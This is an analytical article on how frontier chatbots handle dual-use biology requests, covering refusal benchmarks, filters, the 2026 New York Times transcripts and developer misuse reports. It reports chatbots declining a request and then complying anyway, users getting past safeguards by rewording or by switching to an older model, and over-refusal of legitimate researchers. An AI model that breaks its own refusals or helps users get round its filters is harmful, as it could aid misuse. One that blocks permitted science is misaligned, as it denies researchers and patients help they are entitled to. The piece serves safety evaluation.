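# How frontier chatbots handle dual-use biology requests, and what anecdotes and benchmarks can show about it

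## Dual-use biology requests and how a chatbot handles them

Scientists, doctors, students and patients ask chatbots about biology. Most of their questions are safe to answer. Answers to a few could help someone make or spread a harmful biological agent, and the companies behind the most capable ("frontier") chatbots restrict what their products will answer in that area. Dual-use requests fall in between, because the answers could serve legitimate biology or help someone cause harm.

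Protein design offers two harmless examples. Researchers use software to design "binders", small proteins that attach to a chosen target. *Protein design and RNA design*, a review of the field, describes a binder to the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein on the surface of some tumour cells. Its designers built it into immune cells that attack brain tumours. The review also covers *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, in which Vázquez Torres, Benard Valle and colleagues (2024) designed proteins that block the toxins in snakebites. The two kinds of project use almost entirely the same tools. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* describes cancer binders designed with the programs RFdiffusion, ProteinMPNN and BindCraft, and *Engineering Antivenom*, a review of snakebite research, lists the same three.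 A scientist who wants a chatbot's help with either kind of project would therefore type nearly the same request, differing mainly in the name of the target, which in the snakebite case is a toxin.

Researchers define "dual-use" differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applies the term to prompts that are "seemingly legitimate, but could be harmful depending on operational detail". *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead applies it to the target protein, which is dual-use if its source organism is on the US government's list of select agents or requires the highest level of laboratory containment, or if a public protein database labels it a toxin. Under that rule, antivenom design would count as dual-use however little detail the researcher wanted.

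### Why the wording rarely settles the purpose

Helpful and harmful biology often share their first steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions has reason to pose as a vaccine researcher, and a stated purpose does little to help a chatbot tell the two apart, because the chatbot usually cannot check it and an honest scientist may not think to give one.

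In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this ambiguity. They had a language model write 115 tasks in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, keeping the task and the level of detail the same, and then paraphrase each ambiguous version four times. Small changes in wording could move models from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Human annotators approved the "ambiguous" label 97.8% of the time, so the models were not simply misreading prompts whose purpose was clear. However, the result is more about ambiguity in general than about biology, because only one of the seven harm categories includes biological agents, and it groups them with poisons and hazardous chemicals.

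For policy writers, Yuan and colleagues argue, training a model to sort prompts into safe and unsafe leaves two poor options in biology. One is a blanket rule, such as never answering virology questions. The other is a gap through which dangerous detail can pass. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the weight from the prompt to the answer. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt received a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was their product:

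*r = h × s*

A seriously unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and receives no reward, however useful it is. A refusal that points to constructive alternatives can still receive a good reward, because the helpfulness score gives credit for indirect help. This kind of training encourages replies that fall between a plain answer and a plain refusal.

### From request to reply

A request may reach a model through the developer's own app, the developer interface (API) that other software uses to send requests, a reseller, or agent software, which lets a model read files and run programs over many steps. Filters and settings differ between these access paths. On its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply to a verification programme, and it describes the safeguards on that route as more permissive for biology.

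The request usually also goes through a provider filter, a separate system that the developer or host runs to block requests or answers before or after the model runs. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) encountered such filters at all four developers whose models they tested in *BioSecBench-Refusal*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's filters are smaller AI models. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they check everything the main model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The page lists toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects that Fable's filters often stop. The tumour binder and the antivenom both fall under these subjects.

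If the filter lets the request through, the model may still decline it in its reply, which is called a model refusal. A filter can also cut off the model's reply partway through.

What the user sees next depends on whether they are using a Claude app or the API. In the apps, a biology request that the filters block on a Fable model goes by default to Opus 5, a less capable model. The app shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, a program using the API receives by default an empty or unfinished reply with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a category such as "bio". The request goes to a second model only if the programmer has set that up. The same blocked question can therefore get a useful answer in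 the app but no useful answer in a laboratory's own software.

Wintermute and colleagues count filter blocks and model refusals separately, because when a filter blocks a request, testers cannot see how the model would have responded. Filters produced most of the refusals in their tests. Weidener and colleagues likewise attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the access path rather than to the models. A developer can also change a filter without changing the model, so a model's name alone does not identify which system someone tested.

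A reply can also fall between a full answer and a refusal. Suppose a researcher asks for a plan to design and produce a protein that binds a cobra toxin. A full answer covers both steps. Partial compliance covers part of the request, perhaps the computer design, but hedges about production or omits it. A redirection offers related information instead, such as an overview of how antivenoms work, and in a refusal the chatbot declines to help. Weidener and colleagues sort replies into these four classes and add a fifth for text that is off-topic or cut short.

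Intermediate replies are hard to classify in a yes-or-no count. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) counts a partial answer as an answer if it contains the substance of what the user wanted, and as a refusal if it gives only generic or related information. Vague answers can also be unsafe, since Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers that stayed on a risky topic often contained unsafe content. Answers that recast the request as a safer task and then gave concrete help with it were much less likely to be unsafe.

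### Over-refusal and under-refusal

A chatbot can err by declining a request it should have answered (over-refusal) or by answering one it should have declined (under-refusal).

| | Chatbot answers | Chatbot declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Request that deserves an answer** | Correct | Over-refusal. The user bears the cost: lost time, a weaker answer or an abandoned task. |
| **Request that deserves a refusal** | Under-refusal. Possible victims of misuse bear the cost. | Correct |

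Over-refusal is common enough that users complain about it, and it affects patients trying to understand laboratory results as well as professional biologists. Weidener and colleagues point out that when automated research software chains several steps of protein design together, a refusal at any step ends the whole job. Users can also be charged for requests that are wrongly blocked. Anthropic charges API customers for biology requests that its filters block before any output, to deter large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, though it reports few false alarms in that category.

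Harm from under-refusal would be much rarer than harm from over-refusal, but it could be far worse and would fall on people who had no part in the conversation. Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it expected the block to frustrate legitimate users. How much protection such caution provides is disputed. Weidener and colleagues call it an open question whether conservative filters prevent meaningful help to attackers or mainly impede research.

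The table also depends on someone having settled which requests belong in which row. Marshall and colleagues think experts can do this. Their benchmark has a set of benign questions that no model should refuse, a narrow set of the most dangerous topics that models should refuse to discuss with general users, and a set of dual-use questions that should be open only to verified researchers. Wintermute and colleagues hold that biosecurity refusals have "no single correct answer", because the acceptable risk depends on the setting and on people's values. They took their routine tasks from published research but do not claim that an ideal system would always accept them. One research group may therefore score a refusal as an error when another would consider it a defensible policy.

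Either error rate is easy to lower if the other is allowed to rise. A chatbot that refused every biology question would never under-refuse, but it would be useless to biologists. Developers and researchers therefore try to report both rates. In September 2026 OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, which combines two refusal rates in a single number.

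### What a model knows, what it answers and whether the answer helps

Public debate about chatbots and biological weapons often treats three separate questions as one: whether a model has dangerous knowledge, whether it will share that knowledge with a user who asks, and whether the answer would help that user do anything.

Exams measure what a model knows, but they don't show whether it will refuse a request. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, on which Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. The public version of the same model may still decline to discuss the subject at all.

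To find out how much Claude could help at most with a hypothetical weapons project, Anthropic gave volunteers a version without safeguards and compared their written plans with those of people who had only the internet. Because the safeguards were removed, the trial is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would receive. Anthropic also considers moving from a written plan to laboratory work separately, because lab work depends partly on skills that are hard to put into words. Controlled trials test that step directly.

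Evidence that answers one of these questions does not answer the others. A transcript of an alarming answer shows that a chatbot was willing to give it, but not whether the answer was correct or whether the reader could have used it. Refusal benchmarks have the same limit. Marshall and colleagues record whether a reply contains the requested content, but not whether that content is accurate or complete.

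### How researchers find out what chatbots will answer

There are four kinds of evidence about what chatbots will answer. The simplest is a transcript, the record of a single conversation. A genuine transcript proves that a system gave a particular reply at least once, but it cannot show how often that happens or how many attempts the user made before getting it.

User records are a developer's own logs of real conversations. Unlike any outside test, they show what people really ask, but the developer controls access to them and chooses what to publish. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's logs and generated four new answers to each. Biology was only one of the subjects in that sample.

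In red-teaming, testers try to make a chatbot fail. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a prohibited answer. This rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence as well as on the chatbot.

A benchmark puts the same prompts to many models, so it is the best of the four for comparing them. A model's replies to the same prompt can vary, so researchers repeat each one. Weidener and colleagues did so five times per model, and Marshall and colleagues ten times. However, researchers choose the prompts, which may not resemble real use. They also cannot safely publish every prompt. Wintermute and colleagues released two of their 107 tasks and restricted access to the full set, a sensible precaution that leaves most readers unable to judge whether a given task deserved a refusal.

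Benchmarks also produce more text than people can comfortably read; Weidener and colleagues had more than 13,000 replies to classify. Most researchers use a judge model, a language model that labels whether each reply is a refusal. A cheaper method is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares both methods with human judgement on 200 replies from 32 models. Two annotators agreed on 90.5% of the replies and settled the rest by discussion. The phrase search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because models had declined indirectly. GPT-4o, as the judge, missed 10 refusals and matched the human verdict on 94% of all replies.

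Some researchers use several models as judges to limit the effect of any one model's bias. Weidener and colleagues chose their judges so that none labeled answers from its own developer's models. Marshall and colleagues used judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which also had models in the test, and the three judges agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. High agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but judges that make the same mistakes would also agree. The labels also depend on the judges' instructions. Even if every judge followed its instructions correctly, a hedged, incomplete answer to the antivenom request could count as partial compliance in *RefusalBench* and as a plain answer in *BioTIER*.

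## The transcripts scientists gave The New York Times in 2026

On 29 April 2026 The New York Times published Gabriel Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, which drew on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the full text as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Dance named OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Publicly available versions had answered questions about obtaining, making and using biological agents. Dance left out some names and details for fear of inspiring an attack.

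### Who supplied the conversations

Most of the conversations in the article came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt has warned about the misuse of synthetic biology for years and has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He sometimes wrote to the chatbots in an invented role, and often as a scientist with technical questions. One of his conversations with Gemini was about livestock diseases, and one with Claude was about a toxin for controlling animal pests, which Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt to people. He considered some other conversations too dangerous to share.

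In his conversation with ChatGPT about airborne dispersal, it warned him repeatedly and declined to model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse. It then did the modelling anyway, but for a harmless material.

A scientist in the Midwest supplied a conversation with Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. He asked Dance not to name him because he feared professional reprisal. When he requested a laboratory protocol involving a virus, the tool produced about 8,000 words. The answer contained errors, but he thought it could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

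The article opens with David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. By his account, the chatbot produced a plan for an attack and answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company. Outsiders cannot check his judgement because they do not know which product he tested or what the company changed.

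The Times also ran a few tests of its own. Esvelt had told the paper that Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters to stop it from discussing a particular threat to crops. When the Times asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which then discussed the microbe in some detail. The paper got past ChatGPT's safeguards with a well-known technique.

### The White House demonstration of 2023

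Esvelt had used a chatbot's answers to make this point before. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a dangerous pathogen and, according to Dance, received accurate instructions. He put the unassembled components in test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. *my best 11,600-word guess*, an online history of biological weapons, dates the meeting to spring 2023 and identifies the colleague as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector.

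The box made the danger easier to picture than a printed conversation would have. It showed that a professional genetic engineer could obtain real materials by following a chatbot's advice, though nobody went on to assemble the components. Esvelt could tell good answers from bad ones and fill any gaps from his own training, so the demonstration provides little evidence of what a beginner could have done with the same text.

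### How outside experts read the transcripts

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Dance quotes some of their reactions but does not give each expert's verdict or a common scale for judging the answers. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. He thought such people may have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than producing it.

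Other experts pointed to published research. In one study ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult laboratory questions. Another, in *Science*, found weaknesses in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA and proposed a fix. Both studies concern what AI systems can do, not whether a public chatbot would agree to help.

Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could follow such instructions. He compared a virus to a Swiss watch, which few untrained people could take apart and put back together. Like Kuhn, he worried more about people who already had experience. Dozens of experts in the article raise a broader concern, that AI is one of several technologies that have enlarged the pool of people able to cause harm. Controlled trials can directly test whether amateurs or experienced people gain more from chatbots.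 The transcripts can't settle this, because an expert asked the questions in every case where Dance identifies the source.

### What the companies replied

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Times that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. In the replies Dance reports, no company denied that its chatbot had produced the text.

Google said its biology experts had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini transcripts, which came from an earlier model, and judged the information publicly available and not harmful. A spokesperson said Google's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests from other conversations, including the one for the virus protocol. The second reply comes close to conceding that those answers could be harmful, since a company has little reason to block an answer it considers harmless.

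The argument from public availability has some force, because most of a chatbot's information about biology comes from published work, and a determined reader could find much of it without help. But finding scattered facts and putting them in order takes time and skill. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) notes that analysts think such conversations mainly help by combining open sources into a coherent plan and giving someone with relevant training more confidence in it. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much better people do with a chatbot than with a search engine, which neither Google's review nor the transcripts measured.

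OpenAI's spokesperson said that the dispersal conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". That is a claim about uplift, the difference a chatbot makes to what people can do. It could be true even though ChatGPT had failed to keep to its own refusal. The article includes no measurement that would support or contradict it. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

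Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disputed Esvelt's view of the toxin conversation, drawing a similar distinction between text that sounds plausible and help that someone could act on. She said Anthropic had set strict refusal thresholds for biology, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". She also said Claude's suggestion to continue with an earlier version was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. This is reasonable if the older model knows less, but the protection then depends on the limits of that model's knowledge rather than on a refusal. The conversation about the crop disease shows that the older model still knew something about the subject.

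### The report that ranked Google's model last

Alongside Google's reply, Dance mentions "a new report", without naming it, that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology prompts. The most likely match is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the day before the article appeared. Meta compared its Meta AI assistant with three leading competitors on several sets of questions that it thought a chatbot should refuse. The main set was a 501-prompt version of BioTIER, the benchmark of expert-written questions.

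| Share of prompts refused | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, harmful categories | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 61.5% |
| Virology questions marked for refusal | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% |
| Human pathogen questions marked for refusal | 94.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Chemical agents | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |

Gemini refused the fewest prompts of the four models on all three biology sets, which fits Dance's description, but the size of the gap depended on the questions. On the virology set, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both answered more than nine prompts in ten, and on chemical agents Gemini refused more than GPT-5.4 did. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models whose weights anyone can download, refused 21.2% and 13.3% of BioTIER prompts, far fewer than Gemini. Meta also had a commercial interest in the comparison, and its own product came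 first on every row.

The unnamed report could also be a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that distributes BioTIER. SecureBio had access to the model from 2 to 9 April 2026 and used the same benchmark. But the test's conclusions mainly concern OpenAI's models, so Meta's report fits better.

Whichever report Dance meant, the ranking of Google's chatbot as the least careful was out of date by the summer. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of harmful prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added refusals at the level of the developer interface. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave a refusal rate of 66% for OpenAI's next flagship, which came out in limited release that June, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

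### What a transcript can prove

The article includes both transcripts and a ranking of chatbots, but the ranking needs more evidence than individual transcripts can provide. A genuine transcript can show that a chatbot did something at least once. Showing how often it does so also requires a count of all the cases. Ranking two chatbots requires a rate for each, based on comparable questions asked in comparable ways.

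The Times transcripts show that public chatbots do not always decline to help with dangerous biology. How serious each case was depends partly on whether the chatbot should have refused, and the companies and scientists disagree about some of the requests. The clearest failures are those where the developer's own conduct indicates that the chatbot should have refused. Google's newer models refuse the request for the virus protocol, and Anthropic changed Claude's filters to block the crop disease. ChatGPT gave a reason for declining to model dispersal, then modeled it anyway. Esvelt's pest-control toxin is harder to judge because pest control is a legitimate purpose and Anthropic disputes that the answer was usable.

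The article does not give enough information to calculate how often the chatbots refused. Dance does not report how many conversations the scientists held, though Esvelt had been probing chatbots for about three years, or how many attempts each published example took. Most of the refusals in the story were followed by an answer. If Esvelt also held a hundred conversations in which Claude refused at once and kept refusing, a rate would have to include them, even though they would interest readers less.

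Readers also cannot see the full prompts. Dance had good reason to withhold them, but the wording would show how openly each scientist asked for something harmful and how much they steered the chatbot towards it. Earlier messages matter too, because a reply that looks alarming on its own may follow a long and apparently legitimate discussion.

For most of the conversations, the article gives a product name but not the exact model version. It also does not specify which settings and access path the scientist used, or whether the developer had given them special permissions. These details matter most for Relman's account, because companies sometimes remove safeguards for outside testers. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The article does not specify whether Relman's client also removed safeguards. If it did, his result is less worrying, because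 he was talking to a system that no customer would use.

SecureBio's report shows that testers can publish much of this context without revealing anything dangerous. Three staff scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two versions of the model. They gave the dates and the state of the filters, and described the model's typical behaviour as well as its lapses. The model usually steered risky questions towards general advice, but in some cases a harmless-sounding request weakened its refusals. The report does not include a failure rate, because the scientists did not count conversations or failures, but readers can still see how much testing they did and what they usually found.

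### Why a safer model can still produce a headline

A worked example shows how much the missing count matters. Suppose a scientist holds 50 conversations with each of two chatbots. Model A gives a dangerous answer in 2% of conversations and Model B in 10%. If each conversation is independent of the others, the probability of at least one failure in *n* conversations is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

where *p* is the failure rate. For Model A this gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. For Model B it gives 1 − 0.90⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Both models will therefore probably supply at least one alarming transcript. A newspaper that printed one from each would make them look alike, although Model B fails five times as often.

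The number of attempts can even reverse the impression:

| Failure rate | 10 conversations | 50 conversations | 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If the scientist tried Model A 200 times and Model B only 10 times, Model A would be much more likely to produce at least one failure (98% against 65%), even though it is the safer model. A popular chatbot, or one that a tester knows well, can get a bad reputation this way.

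Knowing only that a failure occurred tells a reader little about which model produced it. With the same numbers, at least one failure in 50 conversations is only about 1.6 times as likely from Model B as from Model A. A full count is far more informative. A report of exactly five failures in 50 conversations would be about 68 times as likely from Model B. The scientist has the same 50 conversations in both cases, and the full count only requires also reporting the ones that went well.

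In real conversations, a tester learns from each attempt and may return to a line of questioning that nearly worked, so failures tend to cluster and the exact percentages would change. Different testers also ask different questions, and a failure rate is meaningful only for a stated set of questions. Both problems make it even harder to estimate a rate from a few published failures.

### How retellings enlarged the claim

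Some later accounts of the article overstated what Dance had reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on the article, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. According to the entry, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave detailed, step-by-step instructions for creating and deploying biological weapons. In Dance's article, the step-by-step protocol came from one product, Google's Deep Research, and the scientist who obtained it said it contained errors.

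The monitor also classed the story as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", partly because of a criminal case that Dance mentions. Police in India arrested a physician accused of trying to make a toxin for an attack. An investigator told the Times that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. According to Alexe, investigators concluded that he had not isolated the toxin before his arrest. The case is evidence that a suspected attacker consulted a chatbot, which the scientists' transcripts could not show, but it does not establish that the chatbot's answers worked. The entry's phrase "realized harm" goes beyond what the case shows.

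*my best 11,600-word guess* changes the story more subtly, by omitting that Relman was testing an unreleased product from a company he could not name. It quotes the passages about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and goes straight on to Relman's account, so a reader would naturally assume that one of those three public chatbots had produced the attack plan.

### The case for transcripts

A single failure can matter for the same reason that a transcript is weak evidence for a ranking. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep trying, just as a tester can. With a 2% failure rate, 50 attempts give the same 64% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. When the harm could kill a great many people, a developer may care more about whether a failure is possible than about how often it occurs.

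Repeated attempts are harder than the formula implies. Developers can watch for them, and Meta lists systems to detect and deter persistent misuse among its safeguards. The person asking must also recognise which answer is correct, which was easy for Esvelt but would be much harder for a beginner.

Experts can also find problems that the writers of a fixed test did not think of. Relman's chatbot offered ideas he had not asked about. ChatGPT refused to model dispersal but then gave an answer in the same conversation, so a test that scored only the first reply would have recorded a success. SecureBio found something similar in GPT-5.5, which said it could not help with some protein-design tasks and then continued, sometimes completing part or all of the task. A simple count of refusals would have missed this, but scientists could see it by reading the output.

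Developers have acted on what experts told them. Relman's client added safeguards, and Anthropic changed Claude's filters after Esvelt's work on the crop disease. Google says its newer models refuse the virus request, though Dance does not report whether the transcript prompted the change. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," Esvelt told the Times. A developer can find and fix a specific fault from one well-documented conversation, and knowing the failure rate helps little with that.

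Publishing the conversations is more contentious than sending them to the developer. Esvelt and other scientists worried that news coverage could guide attackers, but they hoped that public attention would push companies to act. Alexe suggests that testers can reduce the risk by studying how a chatbot behaves near the boundary, such as whether it redirects the user to safety information or hints at a workaround, without drawing out the hazardous details. In Alexe's own test, a smaller service called DeepAI gave technical information about a virus that broadly matched the published literature, but no complete protocol. Alexe published redacted screenshots. They have the same limits as evidence as the Times transcripts, but producing them did not require anyone to obtain a recipe.

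Esvelt wants companies to withhold a wider range of biology from the public and share it only with approved users. Sceptics quoted in the article say restrictions could slow the discovery of new drugs. The published conversations cannot help settle this disagreement, because the scientists chose them to show chatbots answering too much. A developer that tightened its filters after each one would not learn from them how many vaccine researchers, students or patients it had begun to turn away.

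## What developers found in their own users' conversations

Scientists who test chatbots choose their own questions, so their transcripts show little about what other people ask. Developers can see that in their logs. In July 2026, insiders described some of ChatGPT's users to The Wall Street Journal, and in September Anthropic published five cases involving Claude.

### The ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and weapons

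The Journal reported on 25 July that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the paper that most of the questions were about poisons. A poison usually threatens far fewer people than a contagious disease, so the total is weak evidence about the worst kind of misuse.

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, lists the Journal's sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, along with policy advisers and weapons researchers. Pearl notes that the Journal did not fully explain how the conversations were found, though it strongly implied that they were real uses, not tests. OpenAI may have found them through routine enforcement. The company uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations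 of its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*.

OpenAI employees thought that someone with high-school biology could follow some of the answers. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, specialists in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate". Neither judgement measures uplift. 이 (2026) notes in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, a Korean summary of the Journal's article, that not everyone who asked got that much help and that the number who did is not public.

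OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and the law does not require it to, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The company told the Journal that it refers such conversations to law enforcement when it finds a credible, real-world danger. One user had reportedly talked about harming family members, which seems to call for a closer look. But according to the article, nobody has confirmed whether the users were preparing crimes or testing the chatbot. Outsiders can't review OpenAI's decision without seeing the conversations.

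OpenAI also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to get harmful biological information. The bans support the second claim, at least for the users OpenAI caught, but the answers some of those users had already received are harder to reconcile with the first. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which leads with a red-team test from the same Journal article, mentions that Claude had refused public health researchers during an outbreak.

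### Whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating

According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, treats the reasoning version of the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, which activates extra safeguards. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached this level and was acting as a precaution. It had used almost the same words for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product.

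The published documents show no sign of the reported downgrade. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to web pages, found the passage about GPT-5 unchanged in September 2026, and in August 2026 OpenAI gave its updated GPT-5.6 models the same High rating. However, a system card records a decision made at launch, so an unchanged page does not rule out an internal change a few months later. The Journal's sources may also have meant a different rating, such as an estimate of the risk left after safeguards.

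The employees' remark about high-school biology resembles only part of OpenAI's definition of High. The definition requires severe biological harm as well as a novice, and most of the users had asked about poisons.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including hacking and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology section describes five cases, all involving working scientists.

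| Case | General subject | What added to the concern | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering a virus that infects people | Work planned at a military institute | Blocked every request at first |
| 2 | Bird flu in mammals | Researcher hid their location | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Poxviruses and the immune system | State-linked laboratory, covert access through a reseller | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
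| 4 | Venom molecules, mainly for medicines | State support, possible use as incapacitating agents | Allowed most of it |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins, mainly for medicines | National programme, request to keep the toxins' identities vague | Allowed most of it |

Anthropic was suspicious only partly because of the subject of the research. In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic investigated further partly because of the military institute. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in all five cases Anthropic suspected the users of having links to a government or military in a country it had banned, of deliberately hiding their location and identity, or both. Anthropic might never have noticed a scientist doing similar work openly in a permitted country.

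Anthropic banned the accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. Its stated reason for the bans in the two toxin cases was that the users were accessing Claude from an unsupported region, not the biology. In the first case, Anthropic also informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator of the platform behind that case returned within days, and Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the report.

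Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. Anthropic also considers it impossible to reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher may therefore be sincere but wrong about a project's purpose. This argument is sound, but it applies to almost any state-funded virology, so it can't be used to tell a weapons programme from an ordinary one.

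Press coverage made the findings sound firmer. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" in 30 days. Anthropic had searched activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and described most of those efforts as ordinary civilian science. The headline's "blocked" also overstates what happened in the last three cases, where Claude gave most of the help requested before the bans.

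### What these conversations add to outside tests

The people in these conversations were pursuing their own purposes, some of them for a long time. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, whereas most benchmarks score the reply to a single prompt. Anthropic could also see context that a test made up of scientific questions would leave out. In the fifth case, much of the concern came from an instruction about how to word progress reports.

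User records can also show what people do after a refusal. The bird flu researcher turned to weaker models because of the filters on Anthropic's stronger ones. The platform in the first case began sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A benchmark would have scored each refusal without tracking what the user did next. One company's strict refusals may therefore reduce the help users get from that company more than the help they get overall.

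A developer can also examine the help its model gave. Anthropic judged that Claude had given the bird flu researcher limited, mainly clerical assistance. But it described that assistance as including planning and designing studies, which most scientists would not call clerical. Anthropic based its judgment on the conversations and on what it knew of the models' abilities, rather than on a measurement of uplift.

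Even a real user's purpose can be hard to determine. A reviewer at OpenAI could easily have mistaken one of Kevin Esvelt's role-played conversations for a threat. Some of the hundreds of users the Journal reported on may also have been testing the chatbot.

### What is missing from the counts

Like the Times transcripts, the figure of "hundreds of users" comes without a denominator, so readers cannot work out from it what share of users ask such questions or what share of dangerous requests ChatGPT answers. If 300 people asked, for example, the published accounts would fit ChatGPT giving detailed answers to 30 of them, a failure rate of 10%, or to 270, a failure rate of 90%.

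Anthropic's sweep comes closer to providing a denominator, because Anthropic counted ordinary projects as well as worrying ones. But the sweep covered only activity linked to certain state institutions, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the roughly 35 efforts had serious dual-use potential. The five cases can't serve as the numerator, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found.

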